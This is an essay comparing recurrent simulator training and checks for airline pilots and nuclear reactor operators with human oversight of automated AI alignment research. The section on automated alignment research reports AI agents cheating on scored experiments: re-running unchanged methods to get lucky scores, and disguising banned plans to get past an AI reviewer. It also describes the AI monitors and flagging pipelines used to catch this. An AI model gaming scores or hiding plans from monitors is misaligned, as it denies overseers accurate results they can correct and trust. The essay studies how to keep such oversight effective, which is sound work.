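# Recurrent simulator training of pilots and reactor operators as a model for overseeing automated alignment research

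## Why people who rarely intervene need deliberate practice

Recurrent training is training that qualified people repeat at fixed intervals to keep up skills they seldom use. Airline pilots and nuclear control-room operators both do it because automatic systems handle most of an ordinary flight or shift, and little goes wrong. They can go a whole career without a serious emergency, but if one does come, they have to handle it well without having met it before.

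Much of the practice takes place in a simulator, which people operate as they would the real aircraft or plant. Nuclear operators use a plant-referenced simulator, a copy of their own plant's control room driven by a computer model of that plant. Some sessions are for teaching, and others count as exams. Pilots must pass a graded session, called the proficiency check, to keep flying for an airline. Reactor operators take an operating test, partly in the simulator and partly on a walk through the plant. The test is part of requalification, the training and testing they must complete to keep their licence. Both professions also have recency rules, which require anyone who has done too little of the real work lately to go off duty until they have retrained.

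Researchers use two more terms when they study whether simulator training works. Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the real system in look and feel (physical fidelity), behaviour (functional fidelity) or the thinking it demands (psychological fidelity). Transfer of training is the effect of practice in one setting on performance in another. It can be negative, as when a habit that works in the simulator makes a pilot perform worse in the aircraft.

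Some AI researchers now have jobs like those of pilots and reactor operators. AI systems do much of the research, and a person occasionally steps in to judge, correct or stop it. Whether recurrent simulator training could keep these people competent depends first on why pilots and operators need it.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants with some examples from the flight deck, is the classic statement of the problem. It begins with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may not make a sensible job. The two remaining duties are to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, to take over or call someone more experienced.

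Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system. Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new value, while with beginners it swings around the target. This skill fades with disuse, so someone who once ran the plant well by hand, but has since only watched a computer run it, may perform like a beginner when taking over. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

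Knowledge fades in a similar way. An operator facing an unfamiliar fault has to reason from an understanding of how the process behaves. Bainbridge argues that people can reliably retrieve this understanding only if they use it often, and that they acquire it only by using it and seeing whether it worked, so lectures are not a substitute. She also reports a worry at the time that automated plants still depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

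Bainbridge argues that monitoring does not keep people in practice, because a job of pure monitoring gives them no chance to acquire or keep the abilities it requires. People are also bad at monitoring. Vigilance experiments going back to Mackworth in 1950 showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

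Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. The company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person can, and it makes them too fast for anyone to check each step. The monitor can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate in the first place, it is unclear what standard to use.

To keep skills from fading, she recommended that operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or use a simulator where that is impossible. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of the process, but training fast, accurate reactions requires a high-fidelity one. She warned against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, since operators would then stop trusting it. She also noted that simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so training has to teach general problem-solving strategies. Her final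 irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in operator training.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give an economic reason why an organisation might not make that investment. In their model, people and an automated checker both look for errors. Under most of the conditions they consider, a better checker lowers the benefit of extra human skill while the checker works. An organisation that weighs the cost of training against the cost of errors therefore trains less as its checker improves. In their worked example, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8 percent for the organisation with the worst. But the organisation with the best checker keeps up no routine practice, and when the checker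 first fails, it catches 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent for the organisation with the worst. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it, so the loss does not result from complacency.

Organisations also cannot rely on retraining people after the checker has failed. If new training takes four periods to have an effect and skill shrinks by 10 percent a period, an organisation that needs 1 unit of skill throughout has to start with 1.372 units (1 divided by 0.9 three times).

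These numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't come from a real workplace. The closest real observation comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite a study of several colonoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). After the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, the detection rate in procedures without the AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so a change in patients or in effort could explain some of the fall. Simulator studies of airline pilots suggest a similar effect.

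### Three failures that look alike from outside

A reviewer might approve faulty software for several reasons. She may have lost the ability to see such faults. She may still have it but have joined the project that morning and not know what changed last week. Or she may have both the skill and the background but have looked only briefly because an automated checker had already passed the code. Gan and Gan distinguish these cases, which need different remedies.

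Practice is the obvious remedy for faded skill. Gan and Gan summarise evidence that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones, which matters for reviewers because their work is almost entirely cognitive.

Simulator training cannot by itself keep people aware of what the real system is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Training can at most let people rehearse this catching-up. The main remedy is to organise the work well, above all by giving people enough time with the current state of the system before they must decide.

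Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine. People with an imperfect aid miss the problems it fails to flag and follow its wrong advice. Experts do this too, and neither training nor instructions have prevented it, according to 2010 work by Parasuraman and Manzey that Gan and Gan cite. Simulator sessions probably won't prevent it either, but regular testing can expose it. Having people look for errors without their usual automated checker shows whether they still have the skill. If someone finds errors alone that they accept when the checker is running, they probably don't need more practice at finding errors.

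### Automated alignment research in late 2026

Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as intended. It is automated when AI systems do most of it. An overseer is a person responsible for judging, correcting or stopping that work.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives a detailed example. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, try to repair ten known faults in smaller models. The faults include deception, sycophancy (caving in to what the user believes) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents work in parallel on one fault. Each reads a survey of the literature, proposes a training method, writes it up as a short paper before seeing any result, trains the target model for about half an hour, and sends the trained model to a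 separate program for scoring. It then tries again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement it achieves, (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline). The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that leaves any one of them unimproved gets zero overall.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and a single attempt, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Perhaps more telling,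 runs that started from a human idea did no better than runs in which the agents picked their own direction.

People are barely involved in this loop. One AI monitor checks each method's code for forbidden shortcuts before training, and another compares the code with the write-up. A third searches the records afterwards for signs of cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4 percent). In most of these, the agent re-ran an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. In eight, it disguised a banned plan to try to get it past the AI reviewer.

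Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks and later refine the promising methods. The write-ups are meant to help a person understand what an agent tried and why. Bainbridge wrote that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods, and at a rate, that the person can follow. The write-ups help people follow the methods, but keeping up with the rate will probably be harder because there are 1,601 write-ups.

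All this concerns faults that a benchmark can measure. Other alignment work, such as finding out what a model knows but does not report, depends more on human judgement, and its success is much harder to measure. Chen and colleagues cite a warning by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that flawed human judgement in such tasks may leave an automated researcher's errors undetected.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Raj's summary in *AI is now building AI*. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. The figures are self-reported and cover AI development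 in general, not alignment research in particular. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to rate AI-generated work carries its own risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The oversight figures recall a control room. About 30,000 agents were working at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, went to people.

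In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. It found that human researchers remain in control and use AI largely as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon become more important. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Three unreleased models finished training between July and October, so an overseer there may face a new model every month or two.

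Outsiders cannot fully check the report because Anthropic redacted much of it, according to a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers already disagree about what it means. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks the company has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

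### What is left to the overseers

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, is the most recent official description of how people and agents divide the work. Agents write and run code and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Researchers used to build the skill for such judgments by doing the work that agents now do.

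Some of Anthropic's staff had noticed this a year earlier. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. The report describes a "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude requires the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may erode. One engineer explained that debugging by hand had meant reading a lot of code not directly relevant to the bug, and so building up a picture of the whole system. Some now occasionally work without Claude to maintain their skills, a voluntary version of Bainbridge's period of hands-on control.

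Other respondents were unworried. One said that the lost skills could come back if needed, and another that coding will never return to what it was. These replies are fair from somebody who only wants working code, but weaker from somebody who has to catch Claude's mistakes. The first also amounts to the promise to retrain that fails in Gan and Gan's model. The survey is modest evidence, because its respondents were partly self-selected and not anonymous, and they reported worries about their skills, which nobody tested. Reviewers may also be pressed for time. By June 2026 human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and people tend to rush work that is holding up other work.

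The comparison with pilots may not hold, because recurrent training preserves a skill that people already have, and people disagree about whether anyone can judge advanced alignment research. *Training AI to do alignment research*, a forum essay from early 2025, discusses the worry that developers want AI to do this research because they cannot do it themselves, and so may be unable to tell good results from plausible rubbish. Its author replies that graders need to recognise whether an agent is improving its beliefs sensibly, for instance by responding to evidence and identifying the important uncertainties, and that they can do this without knowing the right conclusions. One unpersuaded commenter answered that the danger lies in subtly bad work that is hard to tell from good work, and that fixing a model's mistakes in mathematics or code can feel slower than starting from scratch.

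This is Bainbridge's impossible task again, and practice would not solve it. But some of an overseer's judgments can be clearly right or wrong, such as whether code matches its description, whether training data was copied from a benchmark, or whether a re-run was passed off as progress. Chen and colleagues report attempts at cheating of this kind, and detecting it, at least, is a skill to maintain. Repeated simulator sessions, scheduled checks and minimum amounts of real work keep pilots and reactor operators in practice. The question is whether they could also keep overseers able to judge research they no longer do by hand.

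## How airlines train and check their pilots

Airline pilots do most of their emergency practice on scheduled visits to a training centre. United Airlines brings all its pilots to Denver, where it runs 86 simulators and other training devices day and night, 362 days a year. Each pilot returns every nine months, according to Halldale Group's October 2026 article *Inside the World’s Largest Airline Training Center*.

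For these visits, US airlines can follow the standard schedule of training and checks in Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers airlines, or design their own under the Advanced Qualification Program (AQP) with approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). United has designed its own. Either way, pilots study on the ground, practise separate manoeuvres in a simulator and fly complete simulated flights.

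### From the classroom to the debrief

A jet pilot on the standard schedule gets 24 hours of ground training a year, unless the FAA approves fewer. *Training Program*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), lists the subjects, which include fire, loss of cabin pressure, evacuation and past accidents. Pilots also train in crew resource management, which means making good use of everything available to the crew, including each other. A quiz or similar review checks what each pilot still knows about the aircraft.

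The simulator session falls between a briefing and a debriefing. The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017), a guide for airlines, gives an example timetable for pilots learning a new aircraft, with an hour and a half of briefing, four hours in the simulator and an hour of debriefing. Recurrent sessions can be about as long. The simulator course that can replace some checks on the standard schedule must include at least four hours at the controls.

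Pilots spend some of this time on manoeuvres, short exercises such as continuing a takeoff after an engine fails or escaping from windshear, a sudden change of wind near the ground. The instructor can repeat an exercise immediately, so a pilot can get a lot of practice in an hour. Under AQP, the graded version is called a maneuvers validation and normally takes two hours per pilot. If a pilot does a manoeuvre badly, the instructor can teach it and have the pilot repeat it, and this does not count as a failure. A pilot who cannot reach the standard in the scheduled time needs another training session.

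The FAA's guide attributes most accidents to a chain of errors that builds up over a flight. Such a chain has no time to form when crews practise manoeuvres one at a time, so they also fly whole flights in the simulator, from one airport to another, with the usual radio calls and paperwork. This is called line-oriented flight training when the purpose is teaching, and a line operational evaluation when it is graded under AQP.

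Suppose a hydraulic fault appears soon after takeoff. The crew has to work through a checklist while flying the aircraft. Then they learn that the weather is getting worse at their destination, so they have to find another airport with a runway long enough for landing with weakened brakes. None of these tasks is especially hard, but a crew that forgets about the brakes when choosing the airport may not discover the mistake until half an hour later. The examiner can see how the pilots divided the work, whether one noticed the other's mistake, and whether the captain left enough time to decide.

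In the debriefing, the instructor and crew can go back over decisions that they had no time to discuss in flight.

Pilots who fail a line operational evaluation must retrain and take it again, with no coaching or practice during the repeat. They also go on special tracking, an individual schedule with extra training, extra checks or both. A crew fails automatically if it does something unsafe enough to cause serious damage or loss of life in a real aircraft.

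The standard proficiency check mixes testing with teaching. According to the eCFR, when a pilot fails a manoeuvre, the examiner may give extra training during the check, then ask for that manoeuvre again and any others that seem necessary. A pilot who still cannot perform satisfactorily may not fly for the airline until they pass a proficiency check. This is a sensible way to get a pilot back up to standard, but the final result may not show how well the pilot flew before the extra training.

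Airlines must also analyse each pilot's results, identify those who fail repeatedly, and give them remedial training. An airline may normally let a pilot who is progressing well take the flight check before completing the planned hours of flight training. If pilots fail 20 percent of these early checks at one training base within six months, the airline may not give early checks there until the FAA finds that the training has improved.

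### The standard US schedule

The standard schedule is stricter for captains than for other pilots. The intervals below are in calendar months.

| Requirement | Captain | Other pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Proficiency check | Every 12 months | Every 24 months, or line-oriented flight training instead |
| Additional simulator requirement | Every 6 months, a proficiency check or an approved simulator course | Every 12 months, a proficiency check or an approved simulator course |
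| Recurrent ground training | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |
| Stall and upset training | Every 24 months, with bounced landings every 36 | Every 24 months, with bounced landings every 36 |
| Leadership and mentoring course | Every 36 months | None |
| Line check on a real flight | Every 12 months | None |

One check can meet more than one of these requirements. A captain could, for instance, take a proficiency check one winter, a simulator course the following summer, and another check the next winter. Training or a check completed a month early or late counts as on time, which gives the airline some flexibility in scheduling. Separately, pilots must have made a minimum number of recent takeoffs and landings.

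Read literally, the section on proficiency checks lets a first officer meet every recurring deadline with simulator courses instead of proficiency checks, provided that one course every 24 months is line-oriented flight training. Captains must take a proficiency check at least once a year.

In a full proficiency check, the examiner may waive certain listed manoeuvres for a pilot who is already qualified on the aircraft, unless the FAA has specifically required them.

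These rules change slowly. As of July 2026, the FAA had last amended the sections on proficiency checks, recurrent training and stall training in June 2024.

### Training for stalls and upsets

In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. An upset is an unintended departure from normal flight, such as a steep bank. Airline pilots rarely encounter either in service, and practising them in a real airliner would be dangerous.

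The eCFR's *Pilots* section on what the FAA calls extended envelope training lists exercises that pilots do in an advanced simulator. They fly by hand at very low speed, after losing reliable airspeed readings, and on instrument departures and arrivals. They practise recovering from upsets and bounced landings. With an instructor guiding them, they also recover from a full stall and, if the aircraft has a stick pusher (a device that moves the controls forward to lower the nose), from its activation.

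Pilots must complete this training even if they pass a proficiency check, although the check can replace much of their other recurrent flight training. A check can show that a pilot is competent at the manoeuvres the examiner chose, but it is weak evidence of how the pilot would handle a full stall if the check did not include one.

The requirement dates from the FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), a rule that put more emphasis on manual flying and on recovery from stalls and upsets, after accidents described in a later section. Airlines did not have to comply with this part until March 2019. Many simulators still lacked the data to reproduce a full stall or an upset recovery realistically, according to FAA guidance reported by the Flight Safety Foundation.

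### The Advanced Qualification Program

The Advanced Qualification Program (AQP) began in 1990, after a joint government and industry task force recommended basing the approval of training more on its content than on the number of hours. To join, an airline lists the tasks in each job and the knowledge and skills they require. It then writes a standard for each task, including the minimum performance, the flight conditions and how an evaluator will test it. The airline must also show that every departure from the ordinary rules is at least as safe as what it replaces.

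The interval between sessions depends partly on how much practice ordinary flying provides. Under the FAA's guide, crews cover critical objectives in every evaluation period and currency objectives once in each complete cycle. The airline can put a task in the currency group if pilots do it often enough in normal service to stay proficient. A cycle initially lasts up to 24 months and contains at least two evaluation periods of equal length.

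This arrangement depends on assumptions about how long skills last, which can be tested with a "first look". The eCFR's *Advanced Qualification Program* defines this as an assessment of designated tasks before any briefing, training or practice on those tasks in the training session. It measures what pilots have retained since their last session, whereas an ordinary check after a morning of practice would mostly measure how quickly they can relearn.

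The airline lists manoeuvres that pilots are likely to lose skill in through infrequent practice, and the FAA approves the list. The airline samples from it so that its crews cover every item during the evaluation period. An instructor may introduce an item at the start of the simulator session, after a warm-up on other manoeuvres, or within a full simulated flight. The instructor records a grade for the first attempt, on the scale used in the maneuvers validation, before letting the crew practise.

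The FAA describes first look as a "no-jeopardy event". A pilot who performs poorly does not fail, but must train to proficiency before the line operational evaluation. The grades mainly measure how well crews as a group have kept their skills. If many crews fly the same manoeuvre poorly, the interval between training sessions is probably too long or the training is poor, and extra practice for a few individuals would not solve the problem. An airline may also count a first-look attempt towards the maneuvers validation, but only if a qualified evaluator grades it.

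Pilots probably do somewhat better on a first look than they would without warning on an ordinary working day. They know when they are due at the training centre and can study beforehand, even if nobody has told them which manoeuvres to expect. A warm-up also gets them used to the simulator again. Still, because the first look comes before the refresher, it is a much better measure of fading skill than a grade given at the end.

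The FAA can extend an airline's training cycle to at most 36 months, but only if the airline shows that its people keep their knowledge and skills under the existing schedule and gives good reason to expect no dangerous loss under the longer one. The airline keeps the extension only while its data and an independent FAA evaluation continue to support it. This requirement partly addresses the problem in Gan and Gan's model, because an airline must measure the loss of skill before it can train less often.

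Outsiders may not be able to check the measurements, because an airline can ask the FAA to keep its AQP data confidential as commercial information.

United pilots have a maneuvers validation on one visit and a line operational evaluation on the next, so they do each every 18 months. The airline chooses training content based partly on recorded flight data, voluntary safety reports and observations of normal flights. It emphasizes controlling and monitoring the aircraft's path, both by hand and through the automation.

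United's director of flight training operations, Jeff Ohman, told Halldale Group that monitoring is an active skill. At United, the two pilots first agree on the path they want, and the monitoring pilot then calls out any departure from it so that the flying pilot can respond. Having a specific path to check and departures to call out may help with the lapses of attention that Bainbridge described. Ohman credits the programme with reducing the rate of unstabilised approaches, in which the aircraft's speed, path or configuration is not under proper control before landing. He gave no figures, and an airline's account of its own training is weak evidence that the training works.

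### European checks and evidence-based training

European airlines traditionally give each pilot two kinds of check. The operator proficiency check, held every six months, tests whether the pilot can handle normal and emergency procedures as the airline requires. The licence proficiency check renews the pilot's qualification on the aircraft type every year, and airlines commonly combine it with one of the six-monthly checks. Regulators set the minimum frequency, while operators decide much of how to deliver the training, according to *Pilot training review*, Fletcher's 2017 literature review for the UK Civil Aviation Authority.

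A fixed list of exercises can become a poor match for the problems crews face. Modern aircraft can also fail in more ways than any airline could rehearse. Fletcher found that training was therefore moving towards general competencies, such as diagnosing problems and sharing out work, which give a pilot some chance of coping with an unfamiliar failure. Bainbridge had recommended much the same in 1983.

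Evidence-based training is a recurrent programme based on this idea. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, described it in a manual, Doc 9995. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has since written rules that let an airline replace the two traditional checks with an approved programme. The airline uses evidence from accident reports, recorded flight data and training results to help decide which problems to cover in the simulator.

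Each module has three phases. In the evaluation phase, the crew flies a realistic scenario while the instructor looks for strengths and weaknesses. In the manoeuvres phase, the crew practises demanding handling exercises. In the scenario phase, the crew deals with further realistic problems, and the instructor can concentrate on the weaknesses found in the evaluation phase.

Instructors grade competencies as well as the outcome of the flight. Fletcher's review covers eight:

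- flying the aircraft by hand
- flying it through the automation
- situational awareness
- problem solving and decision making
- workload management
- application of procedures
- communication
- leadership and teamwork

Two crews might both land safely after the same fault but receive quite different grades, because one planned ahead and the other was lucky with the weather. Grading how people work is attractive for work such as research, where outcomes are slow to appear or hard to judge, but it relies more on the grader's opinion. An instructor can compare an altitude with a number, but has to interpret behaviour to grade leadership.

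The evaluation phase, like first look, comes before the training. Instructors use it mainly to decide what a particular crew should work on next, whereas airlines use first look to learn whether their crews in general are keeping their skills between sessions.

Michael Varney, who helped create evidence-based training while at Airbus, argues that many airline programmes have drifted towards assessment and away from helping pilots improve. Halldale Group's *Preparing Pilots for Pressure*, a preview of a September 2026 training conference, describes his alternative, which combines safety data with deliberate coaching. Varney runs a company with more than 90 airline clients and is promoting his own framework, so he has an interest in finding fault with existing programmes. But his concern is plausible, because pilots who think the instructor is always examining them have a reason to hide uncertainty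 and choose the safest-looking answer, and an instructor who is busy grading has less time to coach.

Another speaker, the Etihad captain and instructor Cristian Mandu, argues that training develops technical competence but largely overlooks confidence under pressure.

The evidence for the newer methods was limited when Fletcher's team searched the literature in 2015. They found many studies of pilots' difficulties that ended by recommending training, but few that explained how to design or deliver it. They also found too little evaluation of whether courses worked. Choosing exercises from good data makes it more likely that pilots practise relevant problems, but it takes separate evidence to show that they then handle those problems better in the air.

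### Who grades the pilots

In the United States, most examiners are check pilots. They are qualified pilots whom the FAA individually approves to evaluate others, according to FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024). A check pilot decides whether a colleague has met the standard for a particular aircraft before the colleague leaves training, and whether they still meet it later. The 2024 rule removed the requirement that check pilots hold a medical certificate, but those who also serve as required crew members must still meet the requirements for that position.

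Under the eCFR rules, check pilots, who examine other pilots, must themselves complete the recurrent training and proficiency checks required of a captain. Those who examine only in simulators must also fly at least two flight segments a year as crew members or complete an approved programme of observing real flights. They study the simulator's limitations every year, which matters because unrealistic simulator behaviour can look like pilot error.

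New check pilots learn how to conduct a check, evaluate performance, respond to an unsatisfactory result, and recognise when poor training caused it. Every 24 months, an FAA inspector or a designated examiner employed by the airline must watch each check pilot either conduct a check or supervise a pilot gaining experience on the aircraft.

An observer who watches an examiner conduct a single check can notice when the examiner does not know the procedure or overlooks an obvious mistake, but learns little about whether examiners grade consistently. Two examiners might both conduct a check correctly and still disagree about whether a captain's slow decision was careful or dangerous. To find out how often this happens, an airline would have to show several examiners the same recorded session and compare their grades.

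The Advanced Qualification Program (AQP) gives airlines better tools for making evaluators' grading consistent. Written standards specify the minimum acceptable performance and the conditions under which it must be shown. Evaluators go through recurrent training and evaluation themselves, and the airline must collect data on their performance as well as the pilots'. With enough grades, the airline can identify an evaluator who is unusually severe or lenient, although that evaluator may simply have seen weaker or stronger pilots. Evaluators who agree with one another can also all be wrong.

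The check pilots' independence is also open to question, because the airline supplies them, directly or through a training centre, and needs enough pilots to operate its flights. FAA approval and observation offer some protection against pressure to pass people, though the observer may work for the same airline.

### Line checks

A line check takes place on a real flight. On the standard schedule, every captain must pass one at least once every 12 months. The check must include at least one trip over a typical part of the airline's routes. For ordinary scheduled services, the check pilot must be currently qualified on both the route and the aircraft.

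During a line check, the examiner can see whether the captain follows procedures on a normal working day, with real passengers, delays and air traffic control. Simulator scenarios can imitate these conditions, but everyone in the simulator expects something to go wrong. The examiner may also find that pilots have dropped a procedure they still perform correctly at the training centre. That is a problem of habit, which more practice at emergencies would not fix. Because the flight is usually uneventful, the examiner learns little about how the captain would handle a fire or a stall.

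Under AQP, the captain's line check falls in the middle of the evaluation period. If the period is a year, the airline observes the captain's work about six months from the evaluations at either end. The evaluator must assess each pilot on the flight individually, including the first officer.

With FAA approval, an airline can make these checks without notice. Every captain must be checked at least once every 24 months, and the airline must make at least half as many checks each year as it has captains. An airline with 4,000 captains would make at least 2,000 a year, spread over all the regions it serves. Pilots can't prepare specially for a check they don't know about, though they are still likely to take more care once they see an examiner in the cockpit. If a pilot's overall performance is unsatisfactory, the airline must take them off flying duty until they complete the approved retraining.

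## How nuclear control-room operators requalify

American reactor operators train under rules that grew out of the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, and licensed operators who had completed all the required training misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

### Three Mile Island

The plant had a pressurized water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it, controls the pressure. Early on 28 March, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve on the pressurizer opened, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A control-room light showed that the valve had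 been sent a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed.

Emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes and began to replace the lost water. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, which was rising. Normally that means there is plenty of water. This time, the falling pressure had let water elsewhere in the system boil, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressurizer. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its steam cushion they could lose control of the pressure. Within a few minutes they shut off one emergency pump and reduced the flow from the other. The water later fell below the top of the reactor core, and about half the core melted.

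The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded in its October 1979 report that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it found that their training had met the regulator's standards, and that candidates from Three Mile Island had scored above the national average in licensing exams. The training was adequate for normal operation, but it covered serious accidents too little and did not give operators enough understanding of the reactor to work out what was happening during a confusing accident.

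The operators had trained on a simulator owned by Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer. At the time, the simulator could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell, so the operators had no chance to practise with the combination of readings that misled them.

That combination had already occurred at a real plant in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling as the pressurizer level rose. The reactor was running at low power and came to no serious harm. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send clearer instructions to other plants, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

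The Kemeny Commission recommended that operators continue training throughout their careers, practise regularly on a simulator, and keep their licences only if they perform well on it. It wanted the training to draw on real incidents and emphasise diagnosing complicated faults.

### The industry's response and the 1987 rule

The companies that run American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. INPO evaluates plants, passes on lessons from incidents such as the one at Davis-Besse, and accredits training programmes. To get a programme accredited, a plant first assesses it against INPO's standards. An INPO team then visits, and a separate board decides whether to accredit the programme.

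INPO depends on the companies it evaluates, which is a reason to doubt its independence. But those companies also have a reason to want strict standards, because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. INPO does not publish its evaluations of individual plants, so outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is stronger.

In 1982 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write rules or guidance on operator training, including simulator training and requalification exams. The resulting rule took effect in May 1987, according to the NRC's *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994). It made simulator training and simulator tests part of requalification. Until 1994, it also required every operator to pass a written exam and an operating test conducted by the NRC itself during each six-year licence.

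### The two-year programme

Part 55 of the NRC's current regulations, reproduced in the eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (2026), covers operators, who work the controls, and senior operators, who may also direct others. A licence is valid only at the plant named on it and lasts six years. To keep it, operators must complete consecutive requalification programmes, each lasting at most 24 months. They take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written exam in each programme. They must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter.

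The written exam samples subjects such as reactor theory, emergency systems, radiation safety and procedures. In the operating test, operators must show they can carry out a sample of their duties, including working as part of a control-room team.

Part 55 lists 27 operations and faults for operators to practise, so far as they apply to the plant's design. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including startup, shutdown, and losses of coolant, electrical power and feedwater. They practise the other 15 every two years, including stuck control rods, a broken steam line and a failed nuclear instrument. They can use a simulator for anything they do not do at the plant. The loss-of-coolant item includes the behaviour of reactor water at its boiling point, which confused the operators at Three Mile Island.

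With the NRC's approval, a plant can replace this list, along with the prescribed lectures and evaluations, with a programme based on a systems approach to training. Part 55 defines this approach by five elements:

1. Analyse the jobs people have to do.
2. Use the analysis to write learning objectives, which describe how people should perform after training.
3. Design and deliver training to meet the objectives.
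4. Test whether trainees have mastered the objectives.
5. Evaluate and revise the training according to how trained people perform on the job.

If operators at one plant keep responding slowly to a particular alarm, the plant should find out whether poor training is the cause and, if so, change the training for everyone. Under the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), the inspection procedure in force since January 2025, inspectors check this by choosing real errors and reviewing how the plant responded. They include at least one case in which the plant decided against extra training, and consider whether that decision made sense.

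The fifth element probably works better for routine work than for emergencies, because operators seldom face a real emergency that the plant could learn from. For rare faults, a plant depends more on the initial analysis of what operators might have to do. That analysis is easier for a reactor, whose design may change little in decades, than for AI systems that change every few months.

### A graded crew scenario

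The annual operating test has an individual part and a crew part. In the individual part, each operator carries out at least five short tasks, called job performance measures, while an evaluator watches. Two take place in the simulator or control room, two out in the plant, and the fifth can be anywhere. In at least two of the five, the usual method does not work and the operator has to complete the task another way.

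In the crew part, each operator takes part in at least two simulator scenarios. The NRC's inspectors expect each scenario to meet several minimums for its content, and one event can count towards more than one of them.

| Content of the scenario | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Malfunctions in total | 5 |
| Malfunctions after the crew begins emergency procedures | 1 |
| Abnormal events, short of an emergency | 2 |
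| Major transients (large disturbances to the plant) | 1 |
| Emergency procedures beyond the first response to a shutdown | 1 |
| Critical tasks | 2 |
| Uses of the technical specifications (the plant's legal operating limits) | 1 |

An event counts only if the crew has to do something that an evaluator can verify, and if the scenario guide gives a standard for doing it.

A scenario that just meets these minimums might begin with the reactor at full power. A pressure instrument fails, and an operator has to take manual control before the automatic system reacts to the false reading. The senior operator checks the technical specifications to see how long the plant may run without the instrument. Then a cooling-water pump stops, and the crew uses another abnormal procedure to start the spare.

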